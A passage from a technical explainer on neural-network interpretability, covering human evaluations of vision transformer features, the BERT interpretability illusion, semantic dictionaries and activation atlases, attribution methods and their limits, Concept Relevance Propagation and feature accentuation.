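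The study covered six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models of about the same size as ViT-B. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text. After quality checks, the team had about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. The table shows the scores for each model, with clicks on a scale of 0 to 100:

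| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on clicks, plausibility and agreement. Models were more interpretable when their features were active in small, confined areas, perhaps because people then had something definite to point at. The rank correlation between how confined the features were and click scores was 0.91, though across only six models. Interpretability did not increase with how well the models classified images, divided them into regions or grouped the parts of an object.

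The scores depend on imperfect measures. A heatmap only estimates where a feature is active. When the team rescored the clicks with another kind of heatmap, every model's score fell by 6 to 14 points, but ViT-B stayed in first place. CLIP judged the plausibility of descriptions but was also one of the models under test. Six other judges still ranked ViT-B first and SigLIP last among the five models of that size.

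People's confidence was a poor guide to how good their descriptions were, with a correlation of only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but those features came last on both clicks and agreement. A researcher's confidence about what a feature represents after looking at examples is therefore weak evidence that the interpretation is right.

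### Shared content and extreme examples

Real examples can mislead people without lowering their scores in the two-photograph task. Zimmermann and colleagues mention a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most would probably all show birds, so people could mistake it for a bird detector. This wouldn't hurt their scores, because the right answer is usually another bird, but they would wrongly predict how the unit responds to a feather duster or a plucked chicken.

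In the 2021 covering experiment, photographs blurred everywhere except the important part worked no better than ordinary ones. This may be because, like heatmaps, they show where a pattern is but not what it is.

The images that activate a unit most also give a poor idea of how it responds to images that activate it less. The 2023 team repeated the two-photograph task for ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP's method. They kept the extreme references but took the test photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Even at the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply with real references and almost to chance with synthetic ones. The researchers didn't test synthetic references at the 95th or 85th percentile.

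The 99th percentile is still a strong response by most standards. Only about 12,800 of the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set activate the unit more. The nine references come from a tiny part of that top 1%, which is a practical reason to share Zhou and colleagues' statistical objections to showing only the top few. The researchers also couldn't predict which units would remain understandable, because units that were easy at the extremes often became hard.

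The harder task would be unfair if the strongest photographs formed a separate group with their own pattern. The team checked for such a group and found that the number of photographs tapered off smoothly as activation rose. This makes a separate group less likely, but a smooth curve can still include different kinds of photograph. For example, the skiing channel that Oikarinen and Weng described responds to dogs at moderate activations, and the skiing and dog photographs could together form one smooth curve. In that case, the drop in accuracy would be a fair measure of what the top examples leave out.

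### One neuron, three meanings

Dataset examples also depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied an early language model whose last layer can represent a sentence as 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and found the ten sentences that activated it most in each of four text collections. For neuron 221, three of the collections suggested quite different meanings:

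| Collection | What the strongest sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | They asked about the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They described an event and began with its date |
| Novels | A character took something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Anyone who saw only one of these lists could have labelled the neuron with some confidence, but the other lists would have contradicted the label.

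To find out how common this is, the team gave annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Two annotators judged each set. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, and 14 per cent of the random selections. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The result for random directions matches what Szegedy and colleagues had seen in image classifiers.

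The sentences that rank highest on a neuron can form a coherent list for reasons that have little to do with the neuron. BERT places sentences with similar content close together, and each collection occupies its own region of the space, so a simple linear classifier can tell most of the collections apart. Sorting a collection by one neuron picks out whichever cluster of sentences lies furthest along that neuron's direction. These sentences resemble one another because they are close together in all 768 dimensions, of which the neuron measures only one. In another collection, an unrelated cluster may lie furthest out.

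A few unusual sentences are also top examples for many different neurons. Among the Quora questions, one about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. The 1 per cent of questions that lay furthest from the others filled 48 per cent of the top-ten places. Someone comparing neurons could therefore keep finding "patterns" in the same odd sentences. But these outliers don't explain the whole illusion, which persisted when the team removed the most distant 10 per cent.

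The annotators may have imagined some of the patterns. One found 56 patterns for every 100 directions, while another found 160.

Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some meanings that held across collections. They counted the combinations of neuron and word in which the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, between 23 and 30 per cent of combinations showed this pattern. Only 1.9 per cent showed it in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce.

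They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Merging the datasets may not be enough. When they compared two datasets at a time, the activations of the top ten sentences overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the rest, a merged top ten would contain sentences from only one dataset, so it is safer to list the top sentences for each dataset separately.

The team did not test image networks, but an auditor looking for the source tag on horse photographs could run into the same problem. If the auditor retrieves examples from a collection without source tags, the examples for a lettering channel might all be street signs and book covers, with nothing to suggest that the channel also responds to the tag.

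*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) includes a partial check of this kind. The researchers studied neurons that promote a particular next word and found that the prompts that activated them most strongly came from at least two sources in a varied text collection, which makes an accident of one source less likely. They acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text, and they did not examine activations below the top range.

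## Combining neuron pictures with activations and attribution on a given input

Synthesised pictures and dataset examples both describe a neuron in general. To understand how a network classified a particular photograph, we also need to know which neurons were active, where they were active and how much they affected the answer. When Olah and Satyanarayan announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in 2018, they wrote that their earlier pictures had left out how neurons "actually connect to what the network does in practice". Their article combined the pictures with the activations for a real input and an estimate of how much each activation contributed to the output.

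The article's main example compares GoogLeNet's evidence for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" in a photograph of a puppy and a kitten.

### Pictures next to activations

The simplest combination is a **semantic dictionary**, which pairs each channel's activation at one position in the photograph with the channel's synthesised picture, and sorts the pairs from strongest to weakest activation. "Neuron 538 was slightly active" then becomes something like "the floppy-ear detector was slightly active". Semantic dictionaries are unrelated to the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn.

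The article uses pictures rather than written labels because words lose detail. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that seem to respond to different ear lengths, degrees of droop and surroundings. Labeling them all "floppy ear" would hide these differences.

A dictionary of 528 entries at every position is a lot to read. An **activation grid** instead treats all the activations at one position as a single direction and synthesises one picture for it. Repeating this at each of module 4d's 196 positions gives a mosaic with the same layout as the photograph. The size of each tile can show how strong the activations were there. Grids for successive layers show edges first, then shapes and parts of animals.

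This layout makes sense for a convolutional network, where each cell depends on a limited patch of the image around it. Vision transformers, however, mix information from the whole image in their early layers, so *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) warns that the activations at one position may depend on something elsewhere. In one of its examples, a feature for yawning animals was active in several widely separated places. A tile in a transformer's grid could accurately depict the activations at its position but mislead a viewer about which part of the photograph caused them.

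### Activation times gradient

Neither display shows whether an activation affected the answer. For that, the article uses a simple form of attribution:

attribution = a × ∂s/∂a

Here a is an activation and s is the score for a class. The gradient ∂s/∂a is the rate at which the score would rise if the activation rose slightly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a floppy-ear channel has an activation of 4 at the puppy's ear. If the gradient is 0.5 for "Labrador retriever" and −0.1 for "tiger cat", the channel adds 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 to the Labrador score and 4 × −0.1 = −0.4 to the tiger-cat score, a net effect of 2.4 in favour of the Labrador.

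The same calculation works for a direction across many channels. Multiplying each channel's activation by its gradient and adding the products gives the direction's attribution.

Some of GoogLeNet's layers shrink the grid by keeping only the largest activation in each small patch. The gradient then reaches only the cell with that activation, which makes the attributions noisy. The article therefore shares the gradient among the cells in proportion to their activations and cancels the resulting checkerboard patterns. This makes the displays easier to read, but they no longer use the network's exact gradient.

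The auditor could apply these tools to a horse photograph with a source tag. The activations of a lettering channel would show whether the channel was active in the corner with the tag, and its attribution would estimate how much it added to the "horse" score.

### Positions, channels and earlier layers

Module 4d has 103,488 activations, each with its own attribution to each of 1,000 classes. To get a manageable display, one can add up the attributions at each position or for each channel. Both totals lose information, as these invented attributions to "Labrador retriever" illustrate:

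| | Floppy ear | Fur | Pointed ear | Total for position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy's head | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Kitten's head | 0 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Total for channel | 2.0 | 0 | −1.2 | 0.8 |

**Attribution by position** uses the last column. It resembles an ordinary heatmap but marks positions in a hidden layer instead of pixels. It shows that the kitten's head counts against "Labrador retriever", but not which detectors are responsible. The article calculates such a map for all 1,000 classes at once and compresses the result into colours that show which regions support similar classes.

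**Attribution by channel** uses the bottom row. It identifies the floppy-ear channel as the main evidence for the Labrador, but makes fur look irrelevant because its two effects cancel. Looking at both sets of totals doesn't solve the problem, because they would be the same if fur had no effect anywhere and the floppy-ear channel contributed 2.8 at the puppy's head and −0.8 at the kitten's.

**Layer-to-layer attribution** replaces the class score in the formula with an activation in a later layer. A viewer who selects the floppy-ear channel can see which earlier channels contributed most to it and which later channels it supports. This starts to explain how the network combines simpler patterns to detect a floppy ear, but it also multiplies the number of attributions to look at. The article estimates that a person would need hours to go through the many channels that each affect the output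 slightly.

### A few groups for one image

Many channels are active together, so it makes sense to group them. The article does this with **non-negative matrix factorisation**. It flattens the block of activations into a matrix A with one row for each position and one column for each channel, and then approximates it as

A ≈ UVᵀ

where U and V contain no negative numbers. Each group corresponds to one column of U, which gives its strength at every position, and one column of V, which gives the weight of every channel in it. With six groups, module 4d would need 6 × (196 + 528) = 4,344 numbers instead of 103,488. One group might cover the puppy's head and combine floppy ears, snout and fur. Because a group is a direction, it can have its own picture and its own attribution.

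The restriction suits GoogLeNet's activations because they are never negative. It also prevents one group from cancelling part of another. The restriction makes the approximation less exact, but *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that the groups seem more independent and meaningful.

The meaning of the groups also depends on which matrix is factorised. Groups from the activations describe what the network detected, groups from the gradients describe what would change its answer, and groups from the attributions describe what produced its present answer. The article's groups come from the activations, and each photograph needs its own set.

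*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020) removes that last limit by stacking the positions of many images of the same class into one matrix. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, compared this method with two alternatives. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows negative values but requires perpendicular directions, and K-means assigns each set of activations to exactly one group. These are their results for a ResNet50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes, with lower numbers better in both columns:

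| Method | Reconstruction error | Change in the groups between subsets of images |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Non-negative factorisation | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.08 |

Non-negative factorisation reconstructs the activations almost as well as PCA, and its groups are much more stable. But as Fel and colleagues point out, a group can be important for reconstructing the activations and unimportant for the answer. For example, a grass group may help reconstruct the activations for photographs of St Bernards even if the network doesn't use grass to recognise the breed. We therefore still need attribution to estimate how much each group contributes to the answer.

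### From one photograph to a million

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, extended the activation grid to very many images. To make an **activation atlas** of one GoogLeNet layer, they:

1. ran a million ImageNet training photographs through the network and recorded the activations at one random position in each
2. used UMAP, a program that arranges high-dimensional data on a plane, to place similar activations near each other
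3. drew a grid over the plane and averaged the activations in each cell
4. synthesised a picture of each average and labelled it with the class that it supported most, on average.

The atlas of module 4c has regions for animal heads, fur, legs, bare ground, water, lettering, people and fruit. The water region supports classes such as "starfish" and "hippopotamus" although its pictures contain no animals, so the network seems to use the background as evidence. In early layers the class labels are fairly arbitrary, because the same texture supports different classes in different surroundings.

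An atlas can also show what separates two classes. In a comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one cell on the shark's side seemed to respond both to a shark's teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. Carter and colleagues predicted that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale would push the network's classification towards "great white shark". A small baseball changed the top classification to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

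They tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 training photographs. The patches produced the intended wrong answer about 40% of the time, or about half the time when the team chose the best corner and size for each photograph. These tests are useful because they check an interpretation of the pictures by changing the input. However, the success rates apply only to comparisons that Carter and colleagues selected, and they caution that not every comparison reveals such a patch.

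Averaging loses a lot of information. If a pattern adds 3 to a class score in half of the photographs in a cell and subtracts 3 in the other half, its average attribution is zero. Averaging activations can also make a rare feature hard to see among more common ones nearby, and the result depends on where the grid lines fall. The atlas shows common combinations of neurons but not how they break down into parts, and its flat layout can't preserve all the relationships in the original space.

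Sampling would be a bigger problem for the auditor. Suppose that 200 of the million photographs have a source tag, and that each tag covers one of the 196 positions in module 4d. The atlas samples one random position from each photograph, so it would include about one activation from a tag. If the tags were right at the edge of the image, it would include none, because it leaves out the edges.

### One picture for every context

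*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives two conditions for trusting its displays. First, neurons must have a fairly consistent meaning across images, and their pictures must capture that meaning. Second, the attribution must be reliable.

For the first condition, the article relies on earlier checks of GoogLeNet. Olah and his co-authors made the pictures without a learned prior, examined dataset examples over a range of activations, and synthesised diverse pictures for each neuron. Many neurons seemed to correspond to a recognisable idea, but the researchers knew of exceptions, including polysemantic neurons that respond to both cats and cars.

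A semantic dictionary handles these exceptions badly because it shows the same picture no matter what activated the neuron. The skiing channel that Oikarinen and Weng described also responds, less strongly, to dogs. If GoogLeNet had such a channel, the dictionary for the puppy could include a picture of snow. A viewer might conclude that the network had mistaken a pale background for snow, when the channel was responding normally to a dog.

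The article suggests showing several diverse pictures for each neuron, or replacing neurons with better-separated directions. Several pictures would show the viewer that the channel has more than one meaning, but not which meaning applies to this photograph. Dataset examples with a similar activation would probably be more useful here, because they would include dogs.

Olah and his co-authors also argue that a detector can be worth thinking about as a detector even if it makes mistakes, and that the mistakes can be interesting. That seems right, but a viewer has to be able to recognise a mistake. If a car activated a cat detector, the dictionary would show a cat, just as it would for a real cat.

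### How attribution can fail

The second condition is harder to meet. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, whereas people usually want to know what would happen without the feature altogether. Suppose that a class score depends on one activation as

s = 3a − a²

and that a is 2. The score is then 2, and the gradient is 3 − 2a = −1. Activation times gradient gives 2 × −1 = −2, which suggests that the feature counts against the class. Yet removing the feature would lower the score from 2 to 0. Both statements are correct, because the activation is already past the point where increasing it helps.

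The formula also gives zero to every inactive channel, so, like other ordinary attribution methods, it misses evidence from absent features.

**Integrated gradients**, another popular method, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as zero, to the actual activation. It then multiplies this average by the activation minus the baseline. In the example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 1, so the attribution is 1 × 2 = 2, which matches the effect of removal.

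With several activations, however, the credit each one gets can depend on the path they take from zero to their actual values. Take a later neuron that computes max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are both 1. If both rise from zero together, each gets half the credit. If a₁ rises first and a₂ second, a₂ gets all of it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges this path dependence and suggests that displays could show how large it is.

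Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorems cover methods, such as integrated gradients, that are complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Linear means that each part of a purely additive model gets the attribution it would get on its own. For networks of reasonable complexity, using such a method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output isn't guaranteed to beat random guessing. In the example above, integrated gradients gives +2 although a small increase in the activation would lower the score.

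The theorems do not cover linear models, and a plain gradient is enough to answer questions about extremely small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times on suitably altered inputs.

According to the article, any other attribution method could replace its own, but switching may help less than it seems to. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that on smooth models, methods that satisfy several common requirements give results close to gradient times input, so they may share its problems.

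A convincing display is weak evidence that an attribution is right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, to see how the heatmaps changed. Plain gradients changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same heatmap for the randomized network as for the trained one. For gradient times input, the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the originals almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible because the method multiplies the gradient by the image.

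Activation times gradient could mislead in a similar way. On a photograph of a puppy, the most active channels tend to be those that respond to dog features, so they tend to dominate the attributions even if the gradients are mostly noise. A viewer would find it convincing to see floppy ears and snouts listed as evidence.

Later work qualifies these tests but keeps their premise that an explanation of a model should depend on the model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that guided backpropagation passes when the task is designed so that different models must rely on different objects. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights.

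### Distance from the output

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* responds to such doubts by arguing that attribution is reliable between adjacent layers, where the relationship is essentially linear. In a single step of the network, a later neuron's total is w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b. The gradient with respect to a₁ is therefore w₁, and activation times gradient gives w₁a₁, exactly the amount a₁ added to the total.

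This justification is limited because each GoogLeNet module contains several such steps, so even neighbouring modules aren't strictly adjacent. An auditor also needs to relate the corner of a photograph to the class score, and multiplying the gradients of all the steps in between just gives the ordinary gradient from one to the other, with its usual problems.

The article also claims that attributions from high-level features to the output are much more consistent than attributions from the pixels. Later experiments on image classifiers mostly support this. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) joined four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for one class fell on the photograph of that class. At the input, gradient times input and integrated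 gradients spread it almost evenly across the four photographs. Both methods improved steadily when applied closer to the final layer in seven networks, including GoogLeNet.

The test is easier for deeper layers, because less of the network remains to explain and their activations already separate objects better. An attribution that falls on the right photograph may also still be the wrong size. Fel and colleagues tested this more directly by removing groups of activations in order of estimated importance and measuring how the class score changed. In a ResNet50, the estimates were more accurate in later layers. For the last hidden layer, where the score is a weighted sum of the activations, they proved that activation times gradient gives the best possible order for this test. But later layers aren't always better. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) finds that the results of every method it tested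 depend strongly on the layer, and that the best layer varies with the measure.

Researchers have checked gradients against real interventions most thoroughly in language models. In **activation patching**, they replace one component's activation with its value on a different input and measure the change in the output. **Attribution patching** estimates that change by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two activations. If the replacement value is zero, the estimate equals activation times gradient with the sign reversed.

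*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports early results in which the estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the measured effects, though they were still useful for finding important connections. *AtP* (2024) identifies two reasons why the estimates can miss important components. Positive and negative effects may almost cancel, or the component may feed into an attention step that has reached its limit. Attention steps weigh information from different words, and one at its limit barely responds to small changes.

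Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error arises because the network after the component makes the output depend nonlinearly on the component's activation. They correct the gradient estimate by adding a curvature term, ½ × (second derivative) × (change)². In the earlier example, removing the feature changes a by −2. The gradient estimate of the change in score is +2, the curvature term is ½ × −2 × 4 = −4, and their sum is the correct change of −2.

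The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. The correction divides the change in activation into five steps.

| Model and task | Gradient only | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the right name | 20% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing numbers | 20% | 7% |
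| Gemma 2 9B, recalling facts | 61% | 57% |
| Pythia 410M, recalling facts | 69% | 64% |

Gradients alone do reasonably well on some tasks and badly on others, and the correction hardly helps on the tasks where they do worst. Even when the average error is modest, gradient estimates can underrate an important component. One component in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest measured effect but ranked 27th by its gradient estimate.

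These findings indirectly support the reply about adjacent layers, because attribution over a single step involves no later layers that could distort it. In experiments on four language models, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) also finds that gradients predict whether removing a sparse autoencoder feature will raise or lower the output far more reliably than probe scores do.

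Features that overlap in function are also hard to assess individually. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes that equally good models can rely on the features differently, so it matters less for explaining one fixed network. But redundancy makes even real interventions hard to interpret. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small language-model-style networks to sort numbers and picked out components with large weight gradients but little measured effect. Removing one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Similarly, removing any one of GoogLeNet's several floppy-ear detectors might leave the Labrador score almost unchanged because the others still detect the ear.

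## Finding where in an input a hidden feature is used

Attribution by channel picks out the floppy-ear detector but doesn't show where in the image it detected an ear. Attribution by position marks the puppy's head but doesn't show which detectors were responsible. Neither does an ordinary heatmap over the pixels, because it adds together everything the network did with each pixel. When Achtibat and colleagues made heatmaps for a bird classifier, the maps almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the species, so comparing the maps for two species would reveal little about how the network tells them apart.

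Their second example is a network that estimates people's ages. The heatmaps for three faces all marked the eyes. After looking at the channels involved, the team attributed the youngest estimate to large irises and round eyes, and the oldest to heavy wrinkles and tear sacs. Their method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), extends an older attribution method and draws a separate heatmap for each channel.

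### Passing relevance backwards

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from an output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. The amount that reaches a neuron is its **relevance**. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i times its weight to neuron j in the next layer, and zⱼ is the total of all such contributions to j. If neuron j has a relevance of 8 and a total of 4, with 3 from one earlier neuron and 1 from another, it passes back 6 to the first and 2 to the second. The sum over j adds up the relevance that neuron i receives from all the later neurons it feeds.

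The relevance in every layer adds up to the original score, apart from any share that goes to the offsets. But removing a channel with 60 per cent of the relevance wouldn't necessarily lower the score by 60 per cent. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) explain in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* that LRP describes how the output is shared among the inputs, not how the output would change if the inputs did. They also prove that in networks built from weighted sums, max(0, …) and steps that keep the largest value, the basic rule gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient, so the doubts about that method apply here too.

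### A separate map for each channel

CRP runs the same backward pass, but at a chosen layer it sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero, so only the relevance that passed through that channel reaches the pixels.

Suppose a class score of 10 splits into a relevance of 6 for channel A and 4 for channel B. Channel A draws on the left and right halves of the image in a ratio of 3:1, and channel B in a ratio of 1:3.

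| | Left half | Right half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map for channel A | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Map for channel B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ordinary map | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 |

The ordinary map is nearly even and doesn't show that the network used the two halves differently. It would look the same if both channels had used the halves in a ratio of 55:45. The channel maps distinguish these cases, and each takes only one backward pass.

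For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap emphasised the black eye and red stripe on the head. The channel maps showed that a channel for dotted texture, which used information mainly from the bird's torso, contributed most to the classification. A channel for red spots used information from the head and from a strip of red in the tail feathers. The channel descriptions are the researchers' interpretations of example photographs.

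A user can also select a region of the image and rank the channels by how much relevance each assigns to it. Gibaru and Nyiri did something similar with 200 annotated photographs of cats and dogs. The heads received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the bodies, and relevance reached the two regions largely through different channels.

Relevance can also link one hidden channel to earlier ones. In a photograph of a bee-eater, a channel that Achtibat and colleagues called "animal on branch" got much of its relevance from earlier channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

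The auditor with the horse photographs could use the map for the lettering channel to estimate how much the source tag in the corner contributed to the "horse" score through that channel.

### Examples in which the channel mattered

To interpret a channel's map, a person still needs to know what the channel responds to. Dataset examples are usually chosen because they activate the channel most, but a channel can be very active without affecting the network's answer. Achtibat and colleagues therefore propose **relevance maximisation**, which ranks photographs by how relevant the channel is to a chosen class.

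For example, suppose a fur channel has these invented values:

| Photograph | Activation | Relevance to "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Rug | 10 | 0.2 |
| Dog | 6 | 3 |

Ranking examples by relevance puts the dog ahead of the rug, even though the rug activates the channel more strongly. The relevance ranking depends on the class, so one channel can have several sets of examples, each showing how the network uses it for a different answer. The team also uses the channel's map to hide the irrelevant parts of each example, so a viewer sees the fur rather than the whole dog.

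This helps explain a classification, but it can give a narrow idea of what the channel responds to. Examples ranked by relevance to "dog" will mostly show dogs, even if the channel responds equally to rugs. Since total relevance equals the class score, the ranking may also place photographs with high scores above those in which the channel contributed a larger share of the score. Any errors in LRP also affect which examples are chosen, so it seems sensible to look at both rankings.

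### A watermark in several classes

Achtibat and colleagues used these tools to study VGG-16, an older convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The heatmap for a photograph of a safe highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where the photograph had a watermark. They ranked the channels by relevance within that band. The examples with the highest activations suggested that the top channels responded to white strokes, but the examples with the highest relevance showed that the network mainly used these channels to detect strokes in written characters.

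The team then set the 20 most relevant channels to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence. The watermark had helped, but the network could still recognise the safe from other evidence.

They also searched for other classes in which one of these channels, number 361, was highly relevant. Photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers had similar watermarks, which are sometimes hard to see. The channel's maps showed that its relevance came from the characters.

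The same channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Deleting it would remove this legitimate evidence along with the watermark, so the team suggests correcting its use only in the affected classes. An auditor who found a lettering channel in the horse classifier would face the same choice.

### Similar activations, different uses

Channels that respond to the same things can still have different effects. In a later layer of the same network, Achtibat and colleagues grouped channels by how similarly they responded to one another's example photographs. One group responded to buttons and keys. It would be tempting to treat these channels as duplicates, but their relevance differed between two classes:

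| Channel | Examples | Relevance to "remote control" | Relevance to "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons and dials | Positive | Mostly negative |
| 357 | Keyboard keys | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Round and angular buttons | None | Weakly negative or none |

All four channels were active on photographs of both objects. The network apparently used small differences between the channels to tell the objects apart. Channel 446 mattered little for either class but was highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard". Merging the four channels into one "button" concept because they activate similarly would lose this distinction.

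### Whether people can use the explanations

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether non-experts could use CRP to spot a misleading cue. They trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the photographs. Participants saw explanations of predictions on images with the border and had to decide whether it had influenced the network. The researchers recruited participants online and assigned 25 to each of five methods. Three of the methods were:

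| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP maps and relevance-ranked examples | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM, a coarse heatmap from one layer's activations and gradients | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in both columns. CRP had a large advantage over Grad-CAM, which came second overall. Even so, people who saw CRP explanations said the border mattered in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no effect.

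People rated the CRP explanations the least clear of the five, and the detailed heatmaps from integrated gradients and ordinary LRP the clearest. The group that saw integrated gradients was the most confident, at about 77 per cent, although it did worst. The CRP group was almost as confident, at about 76 per cent.

The participants knew which cue to look for, so the study doesn't show that CRP would help someone discover an unknown one. They also saw channel maps and examples together, so we can't tell how much each helped. The team chose the group size so that the differences in accuracy would be statistically significant. If they did so after seeing some of the results, the reported p-values overstate the evidence.

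### Exaggerating a feature in a real photograph

CRP users still have to work out what a channel found in one photograph by looking at others. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) instead alters the photograph itself. The optimiser starts from a real image x₀ and looks for an image x that maximises

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where a is the activation of the chosen neuron or class score, h is the list of activations in an early layer, and λ controls how closely the new image must resemble the original. If λ is too low, unrelated patterns appear all over the image. If it is too high, nothing visible changes.

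The method measures resemblance in an early layer because pixel differences don't closely match the differences people see. For example, suppose two plain grey images are almost the same shade, and a third has stripes in both shades. Pixel by pixel, the striped image is closer to either plain image than the plain images are to each other, but it is the only one that looks different. A penalty on pixel differences therefore allows faint patterns to build up in the background. Early layers contain edge detectors that respond to such patterns, so penalizing differences in an early layer discourages them.

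The results can help explain mistakes. A network classified a photograph of a barber shop as a truck, and exaggerating the "truck" score suggested that it had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for the truck's side. It also classified an archery photograph as a chainsaw, apparently because the arrows' orange tips resembled a handle and their grey shafts resembled a blade.

An optimiser can also add a feature that was absent from the input. When the researchers started from a photograph of an iguana and increased the scores that the photograph suppressed most, one of the results had features of a school bus. A viewer could conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. The researchers therefore use an attribution map as a mask, which reveals the changes only where the feature was already important. They scale the map against many other photographs, because a map scaled to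 its own maximum always has a bright area, even when the feature is absent. The method thus relies on attribution to locate the feature, and uses the altered image only to show what the feature is.

Geirhos and colleagues had found that ordinary synthetic pictures activate GoogLeNet's hidden layers very differently from photographs of the same class. In a similar test with 1,751 photographs from 50 classes, accentuated photographs resembled other photographs of their class even more closely than unaltered photographs did. This is partly to be expected, because each image started as a photograph of the right class and the optimiser exaggerated that class. Without the penalty, the images drifted towards ordinary synthetic pictures.

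A test with 298 people covered 50 channels in GoogLeNet's module 4e. For each channel, the researchers chose an image patch that activated it strongly but that the network represented very differently from the channel's top dataset example. Participants then saw two patches similar to the chosen one and had to pick which activated the channel.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 50.3% |
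| Top dataset example | 55.9% |
| Accentuated image | 58.4% |

The accentuated images were slightly more helpful, though 58.4 per cent is not far above chance. The researchers had chosen cases where the top example was likely to be a poor guide. That is a fair test of the method, which is meant to explain unusual activations, but it doesn't show that accentuation works better in general.

### Groups of channels that contribute together

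A classification usually depends on many channels, and looking at them one by one can hide how they work together. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, look for groups of channels that affect the output together. Their method, CODEC, has three main steps:

1. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each hidden neuron contributed to the network's top class score, and add up the contributions over all positions in each channel.
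2. Repeat this for many images and train a sparse autoencoder on the resulting lists of contributions.
3. Trace each group of channels that the autoencoder finds, called a **mode**, back to the pixels.

The sparse autoencoders described earlier learn from activations instead, so they can also find features that the network doesn't use.

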